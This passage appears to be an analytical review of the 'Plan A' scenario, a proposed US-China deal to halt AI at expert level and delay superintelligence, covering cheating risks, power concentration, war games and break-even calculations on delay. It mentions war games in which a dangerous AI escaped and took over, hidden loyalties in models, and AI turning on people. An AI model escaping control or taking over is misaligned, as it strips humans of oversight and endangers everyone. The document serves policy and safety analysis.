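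Plan A ends in a partial handover. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, notes that the authors seem careful not to call the handover wise. A contributor to *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* calls a handover in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent". Someone who shares that view could still support the plan up to 2040 but refuse the last step.

### The benefits that come before superintelligence

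People can get most ordinary benefits before 2040. AI that is only as good as human experts can still do most jobs, and the number of AIs grows as fast as factories can make chips and robots. In the scenario, the economy is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032 or 2033. Governments then limit growth to roughly one doubling a year by selling a fixed number of permits for chips and robots. The money pays for a citizens' dividend, which most Americans need because only 8 per cent of them have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Alexander expects a cure for cancer by 2035.

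The dividend rises 64-fold in two years, from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. It is tied to computing power, which grows much faster than the economy as a whole, so the $1.6 million figure is a poor guide to how much richer people would feel. Americans are also expected to receive more than foreigners, although Kokotajlo would prefer equal payments in the long run.

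| Step | Keeping control | Avoiding concentrated power | Realising and sharing benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal in 2029 | Developers have less reason to rush | A lead of a few months stays small | People keep using existing AI |
| Published research | Outsiders can spot dangerous methods | Outsiders can spot hidden loyalties, and rivals catch up | More companies can offer good AI |
| Data centres that a rival can destroy | A new race would start with fewer chips | Cheating is less likely to pay | Much of the new wealth could vanish |
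| Halt at expert level in the mid-2030s | People can still contain the AI | Several countries reach the same level | Cures, cheap goods and a dividend |
| Partial handover around 2040 | Depends on whether alignment has worked | AI can refuse to help with a coup | Superintelligence follows |

Under this plan, the work on control, power and benefits overlaps. Governments start spreading power in the first year, and people get many of the benefits before anyone knows how to control superintelligence. The plan delays only superintelligence itself until people know how to control it.

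### Cheating and a faster race

A government could try to build superintelligence in secret with the 1.5 per cent of its chips that inspectors miss. In one worked example, China hides such a project beneath a hydroelectric power station, and the project is estimated to need more than ten years. Kokotajlo adds that if so few chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could do it in months with the chips they have today, and racing would then be even more dangerous than he already thinks.

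That is a good reply to anyone who would rather race, but it doesn't show that cheating is hard. A secret project might discover a design that needs far fewer chips, and it could read everyone else's research. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one reply to this worry is that sudden leaps made with much less computing power than the leaders have seem to be rare. The plan relies on them staying rare while millions of AI researchers look for better designs.

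Tom Davidson is more worried about what happens if the deal breaks down. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. Under the plan, the world has about 100 times as much computing power for AI in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The plan estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. One that took a year in 2030 would therefore take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

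Destroying the chips would prevent this, but Davidson doubts that a government would do it. If America cheated and China destroyed America's new data centres, America would destroy China's in return. The fear of retaliation that stops an attacker in nuclear deterrence would here discourage the country that had to punish the cheat. To stop America from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

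Kokotajlo agrees that a government might back down. He wants the punishment to be so damaging that nobody would use it in a quarrel over tariffs. He also thinks that even if the deal collapsed, several years of extra research would leave people better off than if there had been no deal. Davidson would rather stop making new AI chips and let software improve slowly. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that safer designs may need ten times as many chips. Davidson replies that governments could always add chips later, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips that were making everyone rich.

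How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 were 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a faster one in 2035 could hardly be worse. But if the risk in 2030 were 10 per cent, a deal that failed and led to a faster explosion in 2035 could raise it substantially.

### Whether the deal would concentrate power

The deal lets the American and Chinese governments decide which AI methods are safe and how many chips companies may use. One objection is that these powers might help a president who wanted to be a dictator. Kokotajlo rejects this objection because he thinks a race is far more likely to leave one person commanding an AI army that nobody else can match. Under Plan A, several countries have similar AI and everyone can see how developers train it.

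He concedes that this wouldn't be enough to stop a determined president, because people might see an abuse of power and still be unable to prevent it. He suggests that Congress or the Supreme Court should oversee the president's decisions about AI, and that voters should have honest AI advisers. He claims only that power would be less concentrated than under the other plans for building superintelligence, not that it would be less concentrated than it is today. In one of the group's war games, developers solved alignment, and the American president became a dictator and then divided the world with Xi Jinping.

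Davidson also warns that the deal could collapse and China could then win the race, which would probably leave a single dictator ruling the world. Before the deal, America has about 80 per cent of the relevant computing power and China about 8 per cent. By 2040 America's share has fallen to 35 per cent and China's has risen to 20, and China also knows all the best algorithms. Davidson still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases this risk.

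### Whether governments would agree

The authors give the plan only a 5 to 20 per cent chance, and Kokotajlo thinks the full publication of research may be the least likely part. He is hopeful because governments can change course very quickly. The Trump administration opposed nearly all regulation of AI, then abruptly restricted Anthropic's best models in June 2026. America and the Soviet Union were nearly enemies until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union, and then they planned a war together.

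The group has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. America and China quite often agreed to shut down their data centres, but usually after a dangerous AI had already escaped. About ten of the games began with both countries wanting something like Plan A, and these ended better on average. In roughly two of those ten, a new American administration abandoned the restrictions and AI took over. The games are weak evidence about the real world, because one of the players decides whether the AI is aligned, but they suggest that a deal could be most fragile after an election.

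A reader of the *AI 2040* announcement objected that the scenario leaves out an American government takeover of the AI companies, which an angry public might like best. A takeover would be simpler than a treaty but would concentrate power much more.

Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had begun with American regulation. The government could require companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training, down from perhaps half today. He guesses this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. It would slow China too, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones. China might also take an American proposal more seriously if the United States had already restrained itself.

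He has some sympathy with Plan S, the complete shutdown, which would spare people a decade of bewildering change. He prefers Plan A mainly because he expects any international deal to break down eventually, so people should make progress on alignment while it lasts. He might switch to Plan S if he came to think a ban could last many decades.

### What ten years of delay would cost

The last objection is that people will die while they wait for superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), a philosopher, points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. He compares AI development to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, whereas its critics often compare it to Russian roulette.

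He first considers only people who are alive today, and asks whether they should launch superintelligence now or never. Without it they can expect to live another 40 years on average. If it goes well, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − chance that everyone dies) × 1,400 > 40,

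so it does so at any risk below 97 per cent. This doesn't make a 97 per cent risk acceptable, since many people would refuse to gamble everyone's life at those odds however large the prize. It also compares launching now with never launching, and Plan A proposes only to wait.

Bostrom's more detailed models compare different launch dates. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but more people die in the meantime. The best delay is usually less than ten years. It's longest when safety research makes slow but steady progress, because fast progress removes the danger quickly and very slow progress isn't worth waiting for. The best delay is generally longer for people who care less about the distant future, and shorter for those who expect a better life after superintelligence. In many cases he thinks developers should move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying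 it. Plan A is similar, but its main pause lasts about five years.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this argument a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. In a preface to an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse the question in terms of reducing existential risk, but left this out because of length. He adds that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall.

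His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* is closer to that second analysis. It counts everyone who could ever live, including the enormous populations that other stars might support. On this view, every year of delay wastes a vast amount of energy that could have supported happy lives. But extinction would waste all the energy available, so even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction slightly less likely.

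### A break-even example

Suppose that launching superintelligence in 2030 has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. How much of that risk must waiting until 2040 remove to justify the delay?

Start with people who are alive in 2030. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years, or roughly 7.5 per cent of the world's population. If a successful launch gives survivors another 1,400 years, launching in 2030 is worth 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years per person. Waiting gives each person an average of about 9.6 years during the decade, and then gives the remaining 92.5 per cent their chance at a long life. If r is the risk in 2040, the two choices are equal when

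1,120 = 9.6 + 0.925 × (1 − r) × 1,400.

This gives an r of about 14.3 per cent, so the delay has to remove 5.7 percentage points of risk.

Another view counts everyone who could ever live. If civilisation could last another billion years, and each year is equally valuable, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of the future. The delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.0000008 of a percentage point, about seven million times less than on the first view. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify waiting more than 12 million years.

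The next table repeats the calculation for other starting risks. Its third column gives the result if expert-level AI halves deaths during the decade, as it might if Plan A went well.

| Risk in 2030 | Cut needed, counting people alive now | Same, if AI halves deaths while people wait | Cut needed, counting all future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | More than the whole risk | 3.0 points | Less than a millionth of a point |
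| 20% | 5.7 points | 2.4 points | Less than a millionth of a point |
| 50% | 3.3 points | 1.2 points | Less than a millionth of a point |

The first view is sensitive to who dies during the wait. Bostrom's timing model gives everyone the same yearly chance of death. With a life expectancy of 40 years, that chance would be 2.5 per cent, and 22 per cent of people would die within the decade. The real share is about a third of that, because most deaths are among old people and much of the world's population is young. If 22 per cent did die, even removing the whole 20 per cent risk wouldn't justify a ten-year delay.

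The second view leaves out other threats to humanity. If nuclear war, pandemics and similar dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, waiting ten years adds about 1 percentage point to the risk. To be justified, the delay then has to reduce the risk from AI by about 0.8 of a percentage point. That's a million times the earlier figure, but still much less than the reduction needed to justify the delay for people alive today.

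Kokotajlo's estimates easily pass either test. He thinks AI is more likely than not to turn on people if the race continues, and puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 per cent. A fall from 50 to 15 per cent is ten times the reduction that people alive now would need. Someone who thinks the starting risk is 5 per cent and cares only about people alive today should oppose a ten-year delay, unless AI saves many lives in the meantime. People who disagree about Plan A may therefore disagree about how dangerous the race is, even when they seem to disagree about whose lives count.

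Davidson's objection can reverse the result on both views. Suppose the starting risk is 20 per cent, and the deal has a 70 per cent chance of lasting and cutting it to 5 per cent. If the deal breaks down, a much faster race raises the risk to 60 per cent. The average risk is then 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 60 = 21.5 per cent, so people would wait ten years and face more danger. With these numbers, the deal needs about a 73 per cent chance of lasting to keep the average risk at 20 per cent, and about 83 per cent to justify the delay to people alive now.
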